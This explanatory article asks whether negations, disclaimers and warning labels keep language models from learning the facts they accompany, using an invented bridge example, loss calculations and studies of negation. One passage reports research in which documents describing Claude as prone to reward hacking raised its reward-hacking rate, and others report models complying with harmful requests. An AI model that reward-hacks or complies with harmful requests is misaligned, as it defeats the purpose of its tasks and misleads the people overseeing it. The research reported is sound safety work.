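# Whether negation, disclaimers and warning labels stop language models from learning the facts they accompany

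## What it means to learn a fact that carries a label

Large language models are programs that produce text, and they learn mostly from enormous collections of text written by people. Some of that text is false, invented, out of date or dangerous, and people often mark it as such. For example, a newspaper prints a correction, a journal stamps "retracted" across a paper, or a security manual puts "do not use" above bad code. A label here means any word or symbol that marks a text as false, fictional, unreliable or dangerous. Human readers usually take the label into account, but it is less clear whether a language model does so when it trains on the same text.

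The question matters in practice because developers have reasons to keep harmful text in their training data. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, argued that removing it throws away valuable information, and they rewrote or tagged much of their harmful web data instead. They also found that a model trained on only the safest portion of the data complied with harmful requests more often than one trained on all of it (43.8% against 38.8%, after further training on harmless arithmetic problems). Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, kept every document that a classifier rated harmful, about 5.5% of their training text. They inserted a short first-person comment into each, judging the text against a written set of values, and trained the model on both. They write that each annotated document "teaches two things at once": what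 the world is like, and what the assistant values. By their account, then, the model still learns the document's content, and the comment was not meant to prevent this.

### Reading a text and training on it

Language models are trained by next-token prediction. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows a little more likely in that position. Pretraining repeats this step an immense number of times over a large, broad body of text, and fine-tuning is a shorter run afterwards on a narrower set. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes learning a fact as a small rise in the fact's probability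 at each encounter, with some of the gain lost to forgetting in between.

In this procedure, the model learns to predict a label such as "The following is false" in the same way as the sentence after it. This is also true of purpose-built tags. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) inserts a marker for potentially unsafe content at random positions in harmful documents. The model predicts the marker as ordinary text, and the loss, which is the penalty for poor predictions, is unchanged. The procedure has no separate mechanism for discounting a labeled passage, so a label can make a difference only by changing what the model learns to predict around it.

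Suppose a web page makes the invented claim that the Halvern Bridge opened on 12 March 1931, then adds that the date is a hoax. If a user pastes the page into a prompt along with a question, the model answers with both the date and the hoax notice in its input. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that learning from a prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Training on the page makes small changes to the parameters, and the model answers later questions without the page in its input. The notice can then affect an answer only if training linked it to the date strongly enough for a question about the bridge to bring up both.

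Models can use facts in a prompt much better than facts learned through fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same made-up facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. In one dataset, some fictional celebrities' names appeared only before their descriptions, and the test asked for the name given the description. The model scored nearly perfectly with the whole dataset in the prompt, but close to zero after ordinary fine-tuning. The gap varies, because fine-tuning worked better when the facts belonged to a larger coherent structure, and better still when the researchers added inferences that a model had drawn from the data in its prompt. Still, a model might handle a disclaimer correctly when it is in the prompt but fail to apply it after training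 on the same text.

Models also differ in whether they attribute a fact to the prompt or present it as their own knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, placed false facts in a tagged part of the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the unmodified model went along with such a fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source, and on simple questions it presented the fact as its own knowledge only 9% of the time. Models that had trained on documents written as though the fact were true presented it as their own knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger then fine-tuned the model on documents about ten thousand other false facts, each document preceded by its fact in the same tag, and the 9% rate rose to 86% on facts the model had never trained on. None of those documents carried a disclaimer, so the experiment doesn't show what happens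 to a label when a model learns the fact it accompanies.

### Four things a model can take from a text

"Learning" the bridge's opening date could mean any of four things, and a label might block some of them while leaving the others alone.

The least demanding is an association between terms: "Halvern Bridge", "opened" and "1931" become likely companions. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on invented facts, for instance that Copperton is the capital of Andoria, and then computed a negation ratio:

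p("Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is") ÷ p("Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A model that had grasped the fact would give a ratio well above 1. After training on plain statements, the ratio was close to 1, so the word "not" made almost no difference to the answer. One of these models, LLaMA 3 8B, still answered every simple question correctly, but it scored only 38.8% on questions that chained two facts together. The same model scored 92.5% when the training text conveyed the facts indirectly. These results are limited evidence about labels, because the plain training text asserted its facts rather than denying them. They still raise a concern, because a sentence denying that the bridge opened in 1931 puts the same words together as a sentence affirming it.

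Recall is the ability to produce the content on request, and a model can store a text without being able to recall what it says. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) pretrained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then taught them to answer questions about half of those people. When each person had only one fixed biography, the models could reproduce the text but scored at or near zero on questions about the other half. Pretraining on varied wordings of each biography largely fixed this. Allen-Zhu and Li give the example of a model that can complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" but cannot answer which city Lincoln was born in.

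Even punctuation can affect whether a model states a fact it has learned. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught two small models the same fictional capitals from identical statements. The first model had earlier seen other facts in five formats, including questions and commands, while the second had seen those facts only as statements. Both completed the plain statement almost perfectly. When the request was a list item, "- Capital of X:", a format new to both, the first model answered correctly 97.7% of the time and the second 0.0%. A researcher who asks about the Halvern Bridge and gets no date might therefore conclude that the disclaimer stopped the model from learning it, when the model has stored the date and would give it in response to a differently worded request.

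Believing a claim here means answering and acting as though it were true, which takes more than recalling it. A model can recall that a hoax dates the bridge to 1931 and still answer that the true date is unknown. Sutradhar and Roger say that a model believes a fact when it "behaves as if it does", and they caution that behaviour cannot distinguish believing a fact from having learned to follow it. The usual summary figure is the belief rate, the share of a model's test answers that agree with the implanted claim (Sutradhar and Roger also exclude answers that credit the prompt). *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate belief from parroting by testing, among other things, whether a model holds to the claim when challenged. Facts supplied in a prompt influenced the model's work on related tasks, but the model often abandoned them when somebody argued back.

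A model can also acquire a disposition, a tendency to act on the content or repeat it, and either recall or disposition can occur without the other. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, describe models at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that answered direct questions about an implanted fact but whose reasoning and actions in later tests did not change. Text can also change behaviour without giving an instruction or an example to copy. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained Anthropic models on invented documents that discussed reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by defeating its purpose, but never demonstrated it. Documents that described Anthropic's Claude as prone to reward hacking raised its rate in a small Claude model from 4.1% to 7.2%, and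 documents that described Claude as free of it lowered the rate to 2.9%. The work is preliminary, and realistic later training weakened the effects considerably.

In a larger experiment that supports the same conclusion, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Pretraining*) pretrained models with about 1% extra text in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. On questions offering a choice between a good and a bad action, the share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%. The models learned an expectation about how an AI assistant acts, which a label that corrects a fact might not affect.

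### What each kind of label denies

The bridge is a convenient way to compare labels, since the date stays the same and only the words around it change.

| Label | Example | What the writer denies |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "The Halvern Bridge did not open on 12 March 1931." | The claim, within the sentence that states it |
| Disclaimer | "The Halvern Bridge opened on 12 March 1931. That statement is untrue." | The claim, in a separate statement |
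| Fictional frame | "In the novel, the Halvern Bridge opens on 12 March 1931." | That the claim describes the real world |
| Unreliable source | "A website known for its errors dates the opening to 12 March 1931." | That the source is good grounds for the claim |
| Warning label | "The Halvern Bridge opened on 12 March 1931. Warning: this date is the answer to a security question. Do not repeat it." | Nothing about the date |

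The rows overlap a little. A separate note that a text is invented or comes from a poor source is also a disclaimer, though a softer one than a flat denial. An unreliable website gets some dates right. A novel set in London probably puts the Thames in the correct place, so a model that discarded everything in a fictional frame would lose true information. Negation has a different weakness because it offers no replacement for the claim it denies. A reader told that the bridge did not open on 12 March 1931 sees no other year on the page and has no better date to remember.

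A warning label does not deny the content it accompanies. In the bridge example, the warning matters only because the date is right, since a wrong date would not open anyone's account. A model that came to believe the date after training on this text would have understood it correctly. Belief is therefore a failure when the label is a disclaimer, but not when it is a warning. For warnings, researchers should measure recall and disposition instead. Warnings do not reliably restrain disposition. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) found that a small model reproduced insecure code marked "DO NOT USE" about as often as code without the mark.

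Much of the critical framing that developers add to harmful text is a kind of warning. In recontextualization, they rewrite a harmful passage to explain the harm while keeping useful information. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* describes the aim as preserving factual or domain knowledge while framing the material as risky or inappropriate to carry out. If the material is a working procedure, calling it dangerous doesn't stop the steps from working.

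### What different kinds of evidence can show

Calculating the training loss can show what a perfect predictor would gain from attending to a label, but a real network may learn something cruder. Reading tests put a negated or disclaimed sentence in the prompt and measure whether the model understands the label there. The comparison by Lampinen and colleagues is a good reason not to use these tests to infer what a model learns from training. Fine-tuning experiments give the cleanest evidence of cause and effect because researchers can vary the label and hold everything else fixed. However, they use an unnatural amount of training on each claim. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents to implant a single claim, and Højmark and Scheurer report side effects that include answers trailing off into gibberish. Tests of deployed chatbots involve real retracted papers and products that people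 use, but outsiders rarely know whether the training data included the paper, the retraction notice or both, or whether the chatbot found them by searching the web.

Pretraining studies come closest to the process in question, but they require a lot of computing. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on high-end chips for a model of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. Model size may affect the answer. Minder and colleagues found that some benefits of their inserted comments grew severalfold between their smaller and larger models, so a weak result in a small model is poor evidence that the result would be weak in a large one. Many of these studies also measure how a model behaves without testing whether it has learned the facts. For example, the main safety measure in Maini and colleagues is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests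 with which a model complies, but a model could refuse every request for the Halvern Bridge's opening date and still have the date stored.

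## Why next-token training does not reward ignoring labelled text

A model can store the Halvern Bridge's false opening date despite a disclaimer because the training loss covers the disclaimer and the date alike. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A confident correct prediction therefore costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs a lot. The loss on a document is the sum over its tokens, and when a label comes first the sum splits in two:

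loss(document) = −log p(label) − log p(content | label)

The vertical bar means "given". The second term is the loss from predicting the content, token by token, with the label already in the input. A model that has just processed "The following is false" still has to predict "12 March 1931" a few lines later. Its loss falls if it gives that date more probability, and stays high if it does not learn the content. The label can change what the best prediction is, but the prediction counts as much toward the loss as it would without the label.

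Developers can mask chosen tokens, which means leaving them out of the loss so that the model isn't trained to predict them. Those who add labels to pretraining text have tended to mask the label and keep the content. *Step 3.5 Flash* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 196 billion parameters whose training examples each began with a line giving the type of content, language, domain and source. For about 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was trained to predict both this line and the text. The developers then kept the line in the input but masked it, so that only the text counted towards the loss. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes putting web addresses in front of documents and masking them from the start, because training on them had slightly hurt performance. To keep a model from learning a false passage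 this way, a developer would have to mask the passage itself.

### Two models with the same loss

Suppose every training document about the bridge carries a hoax notice and then gives its opening date as 12 March 1931. A label-blind model might assign this date a probability of 0.9 whether or not a notice comes first, while a conditional model might assign it 0.9 after a notice and 0.01 without one. The conditional model is an example of conditional learning, in which a model learns to produce some content only when a particular marker is present. Whoever wrote the notice would presumably prefer the conditional model, because it would rarely give the hoax date to someone who just asks when the bridge opened.

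On a labelled document, both models have a loss of −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, on the date. This loss does not depend on what they would predict without the notice, so training on these documents does not favour the conditional model.

The two models' losses can differ on other documents. Suppose some pages carry no notice and date the opening to 4 June 1934. The label-blind model has at most 0.1 of its probability left for any other date, so its loss is at least −ln 0.1, or 2.30, on each of these pages. The conditional model has up to 0.99 left, so its loss can be as low as 0.01. But if websites copy the hoax without the notice, the label-blind model has the advantage.

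| Training document | Loss of the label-blind model | Loss of the conditional model |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, then 12 March 1931 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| No notice, 4 June 1934 | At least 2.30 | At least 0.01 |
| No notice, 12 March 1931 | 0.105 | 4.61 |

The incentive to use the notice depends on how common the contrasting pages are. If nine pages in ten carry the notice and the hoax date, and the tenth gives the 1934 date without a notice, a model that ignores the notice can do no better than assign the two dates probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Its average loss on the date is then 0.325. Using the notice could cut that almost to zero. If only one page in a hundred gives the 1934 date, the average loss from ignoring the notice is 0.056, so using it would reduce the loss by much less.

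Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved the general version of this result in *Steerable by Design*, while building models with a separate input for signals about the upcoming text. Using a signal can lower a model's loss by at most the mutual information between the signal and the text, given the context. This is how much the signal reduces uncertainty about the text beyond what the context already reveals. If every page about the bridge carries the notice, its presence reveals nothing more about the date, so this quantity is zero and a model that ignores the notice can predict the date as well as one that uses it.

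The theorem describes the lowest possible loss, which a real network might not reach. Gao and colleagues trained one model only on text preceded by web addresses. Tested without addresses, it averaged 50.3 across ten tasks, against 55.7 for a model trained on ordinary text. The average rose to 56.4 when a tenth of the training text had no address. So some of what the model had learned did come to depend on the label, even though no unlabelled document in training had rewarded that dependence. Unfamiliar document openings may also have lowered its score, but much of its ability was still available without the label.

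The same researchers replaced each web address with a random string and left the final tenth of the training text unlabelled. The average score was 56.7, the same as with real addresses. The labels apparently helped by grouping documents, regardless of what they meant. A hoax notice could likewise help the model predict which kind of page comes next, without the model ever using it as a judgment about truth.

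The loss also doesn't favour a claim for being true. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, with no labels. When the errors were random, a model of 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability it divided between that solution and the possible errors. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8%, close to an even split. In a related test where consistent false solutions outnumbered correct ones by four to one, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. Correct answers were somewhat favoured over one false rule of a different design, so consistency doesn't fully explain the results. Still, a hoax that always gives the same date looks much more like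 a consistent rule than random error.

### The position of the label

The models discussed here predict text from left to right, so a label can change only the predictions that come after it. The consequences for different labels are inferred from the form of the loss, not measured.

In "The Halvern Bridge did not open on 12 March 1931", the word "not" comes before the words it affects, so it can change the model's prediction of each one. But people usually deny a date because somebody has suggested it, so the most likely date after "did not open on" is the suggested one. Even a model that processes negation perfectly should therefore give 12 March 1931 a high probability there, and training on the sentence raises that probability. Training may also raise the probability of the same date after "opened on", depending on how the network stores what it has learned. The loss on this sentence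 is the same whether or not that happens.

A notice at the top of a 3,000-word article can in principle alter every prediction below it, but it probably matters most near the beginning. Once the article has given a date, the model can predict later mentions by copying it, with or without the notice. The theorem from Castillo and colleagues reflects this, because it adds up the possible reduction in loss token by token and includes only what the signal contributes beyond the preceding text.

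The notice can also be missing from the input. Training programs pack documents into sequences of limited length, and a sequence can begin in the middle of a document. Gao and colleagues prevented this in their own training, but had to discard some text to do so. Without this step, the second half of a long debunking article can become a training sequence with no notice in it.

A correction that follows a claim comes too late to affect the model's prediction of the claim. In "The Halvern Bridge opened on 12 March 1931. That statement is untrue", the loss on the date is the same as in a plain assertion. The correction can still affect learning, because the model also trains to predict it from the claim and might learn to link the two. *Beyond URLs* (2025) offers some evidence that text at the end of a document affects learning. Models trained with a description of the domain and a quality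 score after each document needed 80 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. The models learned faster in general, but this doesn't show that they discounted low-scoring documents.

### Co-occurrence and factual association

A network may need to learn very little about a sentence to lower its loss. Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2024 with the invented capitals mentioned earlier. They wrote 20 facts about capital cities and 20 about the animals those cities were famous for, then made two sets of training text from them. The "Narrative" text stated each fact directly, in ten wordings. The "Referencing" text required the model to work out the connection. One passage, for example, assigned green to Copperton and red, blue and yellow to three other cities, then described the capital of Andoria as green. Because the wrong cities also appeared alongside Andoria, a model could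 not identify the capital just by learning which names occur together.

The researchers fine-tuned three models, Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and Gemma 7B, and compared probabilities on a logarithmic scale where zero means no difference. After Narrative training, the right city beat a random wrong one by between 13.6 and 22.1, but the negation ratio described earlier was never more than 0.003. After Referencing training, that ratio was between 1.6 and 3.4, which makes the right city roughly 5 to 30 times as probable after "is" as after "is not". Even the 70-billion-parameter model, after Narrative training, answered every simple question correctly but only 35.0% of the questions that combined two facts, compared with 91.2% after Referencing training.

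Zhang and colleagues argue that models learn co-occurrence more easily than the relation between the terms, and that co-occurrence alone is enough to reduce the loss to the minimum set by the unavoidable uncertainty in the text. After that, training does little to teach the relation. They tested this by resetting the upper two-thirds of the network's layers, where they had found most of the co-occurrence knowledge, and training again on the same text. In the smaller Llama model, accuracy on two-fact questions rose from 38.8% to 51.2%.

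Similarly, once the label-blind and conditional models have equal losses, training no longer favours one over the other. A network trained on a denial could also reach a low loss without ever representing the denial, though this extrapolates from a small fine-tuning experiment on models that are now old.

### Could a capable model infer that the claim is false?

The main objection is that a capable model has learned what disclaimers mean. Its training text contains many disclaimers, along with other pages that contradict the disclaimed claims. A model would predict all these pages better if it learned the general rule that claims under a hoax notice rarely appear as fact elsewhere. It might then apply the rule to a new hoax page and store 12 March 1931 as the date in a hoax, even if no other page mentions the bridge. Researchers have used tags that mark text as reliable or unreliable to test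 whether models learn such rules.

A model can predict a hoax page just as well if it learns the false date it states together with the fact that the date is false. But training on the page doesn't require this, because the loss there doesn't depend on what the model would say without the hoax notice. The model uses many of the same parameters with and without the notice, so a training step that makes the date more likely after a notice can also make it more likely elsewhere. Learning a general rule about disclaimers might limit this spillover, but only experiments can show by how much.

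Some experiments do favour the objection. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, each preceded by the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction after training, the model almost never used Spanish, though it still often wrote in capitals. They attribute this to the instruction making the Spanish unsurprising, which left less pressure to change the model's behaviour in general. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formula for how much likelier a response becomes when the prompt requests the behaviour, and the larger that increase, the less training has to add.

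A disclaimer does less to reduce learning than an instruction such as "You always speak in Spanish", which helps the model predict the language of the text that follows. "The following is false" doesn't help it predict a date such as 12 March 1931. Suppose that, before training, a model gives that date a probability of 1 in 10,000 with or without the disclaimer. Its loss on the date is about 9.2 either way, so the disclaimer doesn't reduce how much the model has to learn. In experiments on insecure code, Tan and colleagues also found that an instruction worked only if it described the unwanted behaviour, and that some later prompts could still trigger that behaviour.

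Models seem to learn false claims even when the claims conflict with what they have already learned. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, inserted invented facts into training text. Models retained the facts that contradicted common knowledge for tens of thousands of further training steps, but lost mundane facts and scrambled text much sooner. The contradictory facts carried no labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether a disclaimer would have made models forget them sooner.

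Even a model that has learned the date conditionally can give it to someone who never mentions a hoax. When a question carries no label, the model has to infer from the wording what kind of document it is continuing, and it weights its predictions for each kind by how likely that kind is. If the wording suggests a 50% chance of a hoax page, the conditional model gives 12 March 1931 a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.01, or about 0.46. Short questions offer few clues about the kind of document. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that training with labels improved results when the test prompt was long enough to reveal the hidden source of the text, and worsened them when the prompt was too short.

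## How well models understand negation when they read it

A model can learn from a denial that a claim is false only if it understands the denial. Researchers have tested this understanding for years by putting negated sentences in the prompt, and early models did poorly. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, gave BERT and other early models sentences with a blank to fill. The large version of BERT completed "Birds can" with "fly", and assigned "fly" a slightly higher probability after "Birds cannot". It also completed both "Platonism is named after" and "Platonism is not named after" with "Plato".

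At first, larger models understood negation no better than smaller ones. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, asked models to complete sentences such as "An expectorant isn't a type of", and measured how often they gave an answer that fits only without the negation. In one family of models, the smallest made the fewest of these errors. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, made them about twice as often as a model with 6 billion. A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions was slightly worse at completing the sentences but much better at most reasoning tests, with accuracy on one rising from 27% to 64%. In a small trial, ChatGPT handled hard examples well, and Truong and colleagues warned that their main findings might not hold for newer models.

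For *This is not a Dataset*, García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023) generated 381,300 sentences about everyday knowledge, most of them negated, and asked models whether each was true. The best performer, Flan-T5-XXL, correctly judged 96% of false negated sentences like "Bills are never part of birds", but only 6% of true ones like "Bills are never part of human bodies". The model had apparently learned to treat negation as a sign that a sentence was false.

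### Current models often repeat the original answer

Yoon, Lim and colleagues reported in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026) that the problem persists. They took questions from six existing benchmarks, two each on facts, logical reasoning and the contents of images, and added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to each question. This produced 105,048 pairs such as "What is the capital of India?" and "What is not the capital of India?" They asked a model the two questions separately and, when it answered the ordinary one correctly, checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated one.

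The eight models did so in 37.4% to 71.1% of cases. The table also gives the rate for PopQA, a benchmark of simple factual questions.

| Model | Correct answers to ordinary questions | Same answer under negation, average | Same answer under negation, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% | 31.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% | 44.6% |
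| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% | 44.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% | 56.7% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna are commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies have since released stronger models, which may do better. But GPT-5.6 Luna did worse than an open model with 27 billion parameters, so general ability doesn't seem to guarantee good results on this test.

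When the models did change their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city in place of a capital. They were more likely to repeat answers they had been more confident in, as measured by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, though the strength of this link varied between models. Yoon and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a model that knows the capital of Spain well should also know which city to avoid.

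The models also favoured certain answers to negated questions. For example, a model that tends to say "Paris" when asked which city is not a country's capital will be right for Spain but wrong for France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, negating a question changed the model's answer less often when the correct answer to the original question was also the one the model favoured for negated questions.

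### Is "What is not the capital of Spain?" a fair test?

People hardly ever ask this question, so someone who received it in a message might assume that the "not" was a slip and reply "Madrid" to be helpful. A chatbot trained to be helpful might do the same, even though the question is grammatical and should be easy to answer literally, since it has many correct answers. Yoon and colleagues discarded 17% of their negated questions for being ungrammatical, ambiguous or changed in meaning, but they told the model that checked the questions not to reject any for being unusual.

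There is good evidence that models sometimes respond to what a negated question usually means in conversation rather than to its literal meaning. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models a premise, for example that somebody will probably be at a party, and asked whether a conclusion followed. Some negated questions used "incorrect" or "invalid", as in "Is it incorrect that...?", and others used "not correct" or "not valid", as in "Is it not correct that...?". The two wordings are logically equivalent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% with the first and 17.5% with the second. It answered yes to 23.5% of questions with the first wording and 84.5% with the second.

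Guessing would give about 50%, so a score of 17.5% suggests that the model consistently understood the question differently. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that...?" invites the listener to agree, and many people would also answer yes. Hasan and colleagues note this ambiguity. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so their results describe quick answers.

A charitable reading probably doesn't explain all of the repetition that Yoon and colleagues found. How often a model repeats itself depends partly on whether Paris is its top answer, which has nothing to do with what the user meant to ask. One benchmark also used unfinished sentences, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", where a slip by the user seems a less natural explanation. The two commercial models repeated themselves more often on these sentences than on PopQA, at 56.4% for GPT-5.6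 Luna and 49.0% for Claude Sonnet 5.

A bigger problem is that the test differs from reading a denial. Someone who reads that the Halvern Bridge did not open on 12 March 1931 only has to conclude that the date is wrong. A model asked what is not the capital of Spain has to name another city despite having learned a strong association with Madrid. The bridge is invented, so a model has no such association to overcome. We therefore can't use the repetition rates to estimate how often models misread disclaimers, though the rates show that "not" can have surprisingly little effect on an answer the model was already likely to give.

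### Models register "not" even when they answer wrongly

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, used more natural prompts, such as "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is". They wrote 648 negated prompts and paired each with a positive version that replaced "not" with "indeed" or made a similar change. They tested six open models of around 7 billion parameters that had not been trained to act as assistants. These models only continue text, so a tendency to give helpful answers is unlikely to explain their errors.

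For each pair of positive and negated prompts, the researchers chose one correct answer to each prompt, such as "frog" for amphibians and "dog" for animals that are not amphibians, and compared the probabilities the model gave the two answers. The correct answer was more probable in 92–97% of positive prompts, but in only 45–58% of negated ones. Accepting several answers for each prompt raised the range for negated prompts to 53–64%.

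They also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs that satisfy:

p("dog") ÷ p("frog") after "not" > p("dog") ÷ p("frog") after "indeed"

Suppose a model assigns "frog" twenty times the probability of "dog" after "indeed", but only twice the probability after "not". It still gets the negated prompt wrong, although "not" has moved it a long way in the right direction. Sensitivity was above 95% in all six models, so they responded to the negation almost every time, but something else often outweighed it.

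### How "not" combines with the term it negates

Zhou and colleagues examined the internals of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. The model predicts the next word from the information accumulated at the last token of the prompt.

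In the first few layers, attention heads copy information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". By layer 4, a simple classifier could use the activity at that position to predict almost perfectly whether the term was negated. The network still has to combine "not" and "amphibian", because neither one alone points to "dog".

By the middle layers, the model has built a representation of the whole phrase, and attention heads carry it to the last token. In Llama this happens at around layer 14. Disabling the heads there sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts.

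The researchers then checked which words the output of these heads would make more likely if the model used it directly to predict the next token. The heads promoted "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". The researchers used another language model to look for words like these among the ten most promoted at each of several layers, and it found at least one in more than 80% of the examples.

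Feed-forward networks in later layers turn the general idea into specific answers. For example, after "not gases at room temperature", a component in layer 22 promoted "metal" and "silver". The evidence for this last step is weaker, because the researchers inspected about 20 examples by hand and found components they could interpret in only 8.

### What the shortcut heads do

At the same time, other attention heads counteract this by connecting "amphibian" directly with words that often accompany it, such as "frog", regardless of the "not". Zhou and colleagues call these shortcut attention heads and found them mainly in the layers just after those that process the negation, around layer 17 in Llama.

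The researchers switched off attention heads by restricting each one to the first token of the prompt and the current token, so that it could no longer bring in information from the words between. They did this at the last token of the prompt, in every layer from a chosen one onward. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral, and the other four models improved to between 64% and 69%. The researchers chose the starting layer that worked best on the same prompts, so the gains are probably slightly overstated. Accuracy on positive prompts was already close to its normal level by that layer, so it mostly didn't depend on the heads they had switched off.

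These results support the idea that the models had processed the negation correctly in many of the cases they got wrong. But about a third of the answers were still wrong with the shortcut heads turned off, so the shortcut can't have caused all the errors.

The shortcut seems to form early in training. Zhou and colleagues tested one model, OLMo 2, at different points in its pretraining. Accuracy on negated prompts first fell steeply, then partly recovered and levelled off. Random guessing would have kept accuracy near 50%, so the fall suggests that OLMo 2 first learned to associate "amphibian" with "frog" and only later learned to take "not" into account. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models learn which words occur together more easily than how the words are related.

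### Suppression and construction

A network could handle "not an amphibian" in two ways. It could make all animals likely and then make amphibians less likely (suppression), or it could build a representation of the phrase that leads directly to mammals and birds (construction). Zhou and colleagues found both, but construction was more prominent. They found signs of construction in 80% of their examples, while words related to the negated term were among the most strongly suppressed in just over 30%.

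Yoon and colleagues give suppression a larger role. They mainly studied Gemma 3 12B, where "not" first affects the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". Its effect reaches the last token in the middle layers, where it changes the activity in much the same way whatever the question. Subtracting this common change restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of the cases that the model had got right. The same step had much weaker effects in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the finding may not apply equally to all models.

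In Gemma, the change at the last token makes some attention heads attend less to "Spain", which weakens the model's retrieval of "Madrid". It also makes other heads strengthen the general idea of a city. Certain neurons in the feed-forward networks then promote default answers such as "Paris", and they tend to promote the same ones regardless of which answer the model needs to avoid. This would explain why the model does badly when its default answer is the one it needs to avoid.

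The two papers also differ on what causes errors. Zhou and colleagues attribute them to a separate shortcut that overrides a negation the model has processed properly, while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to a correction that is too weak. In one attention head, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated itself. Artificially strengthening the relevant changes made the model abandon about 42% of its repeated answers.

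These explanations are partly compatible, because a correction is too weak only relative to whatever supports the original answer, and shortcut heads could provide some of that support. However, Yoon and colleagues didn't find that the heads they identified as retrieving the original answer supported it more strongly in the cases that failed. The cause of the link between confidence and repetition has therefore not yet been demonstrated.

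Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the prompts. "Not a gas" suggests a solid or liquid, so the network can construct an alternative. "Not the capital of Spain" covers nearly every city in the world and doesn't suggest any one of them. If so, a denial about the Halvern Bridge would resemble the second example. No particular date is the opposite of 12 March 1931, so the model would have to rely on suppressing the date it has just read. Neither group tested such sentences, so this is only a plausible extension of their results.

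### Training models to handle negation better

If the correction is too weak, training might strengthen it. Yoon and colleagues proposed a method that exaggerates the change "not" already makes to a model's predictions, and exaggerates it more when the model was confident in the original answer. They start from the scores that the model gives to each possible first token of the answer, before it converts them into probabilities:

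target score = score without "not" + β × (score with "not" − score without "not")

When β is 1, the target is the model's existing prediction for the negated question. The method raises β until another token scores higher than the original answer by the same margin that the original answer had over the next-highest token on the ordinary question. The method then trains the model to match the target scores.

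Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the ordinary question, a lead of 4. Adding "not" changes the scores to 8 and 7, so the model still answers "Madrid". With β at about 2.67, the targets become 4.67 for "Madrid" and 8.67 for "Paris", so "Paris" leads by 4. If "Madrid" had started with a larger lead, the method would have required a larger lead for "Paris". A second part of the training objective penalises changes to the model's answers to ordinary questions.

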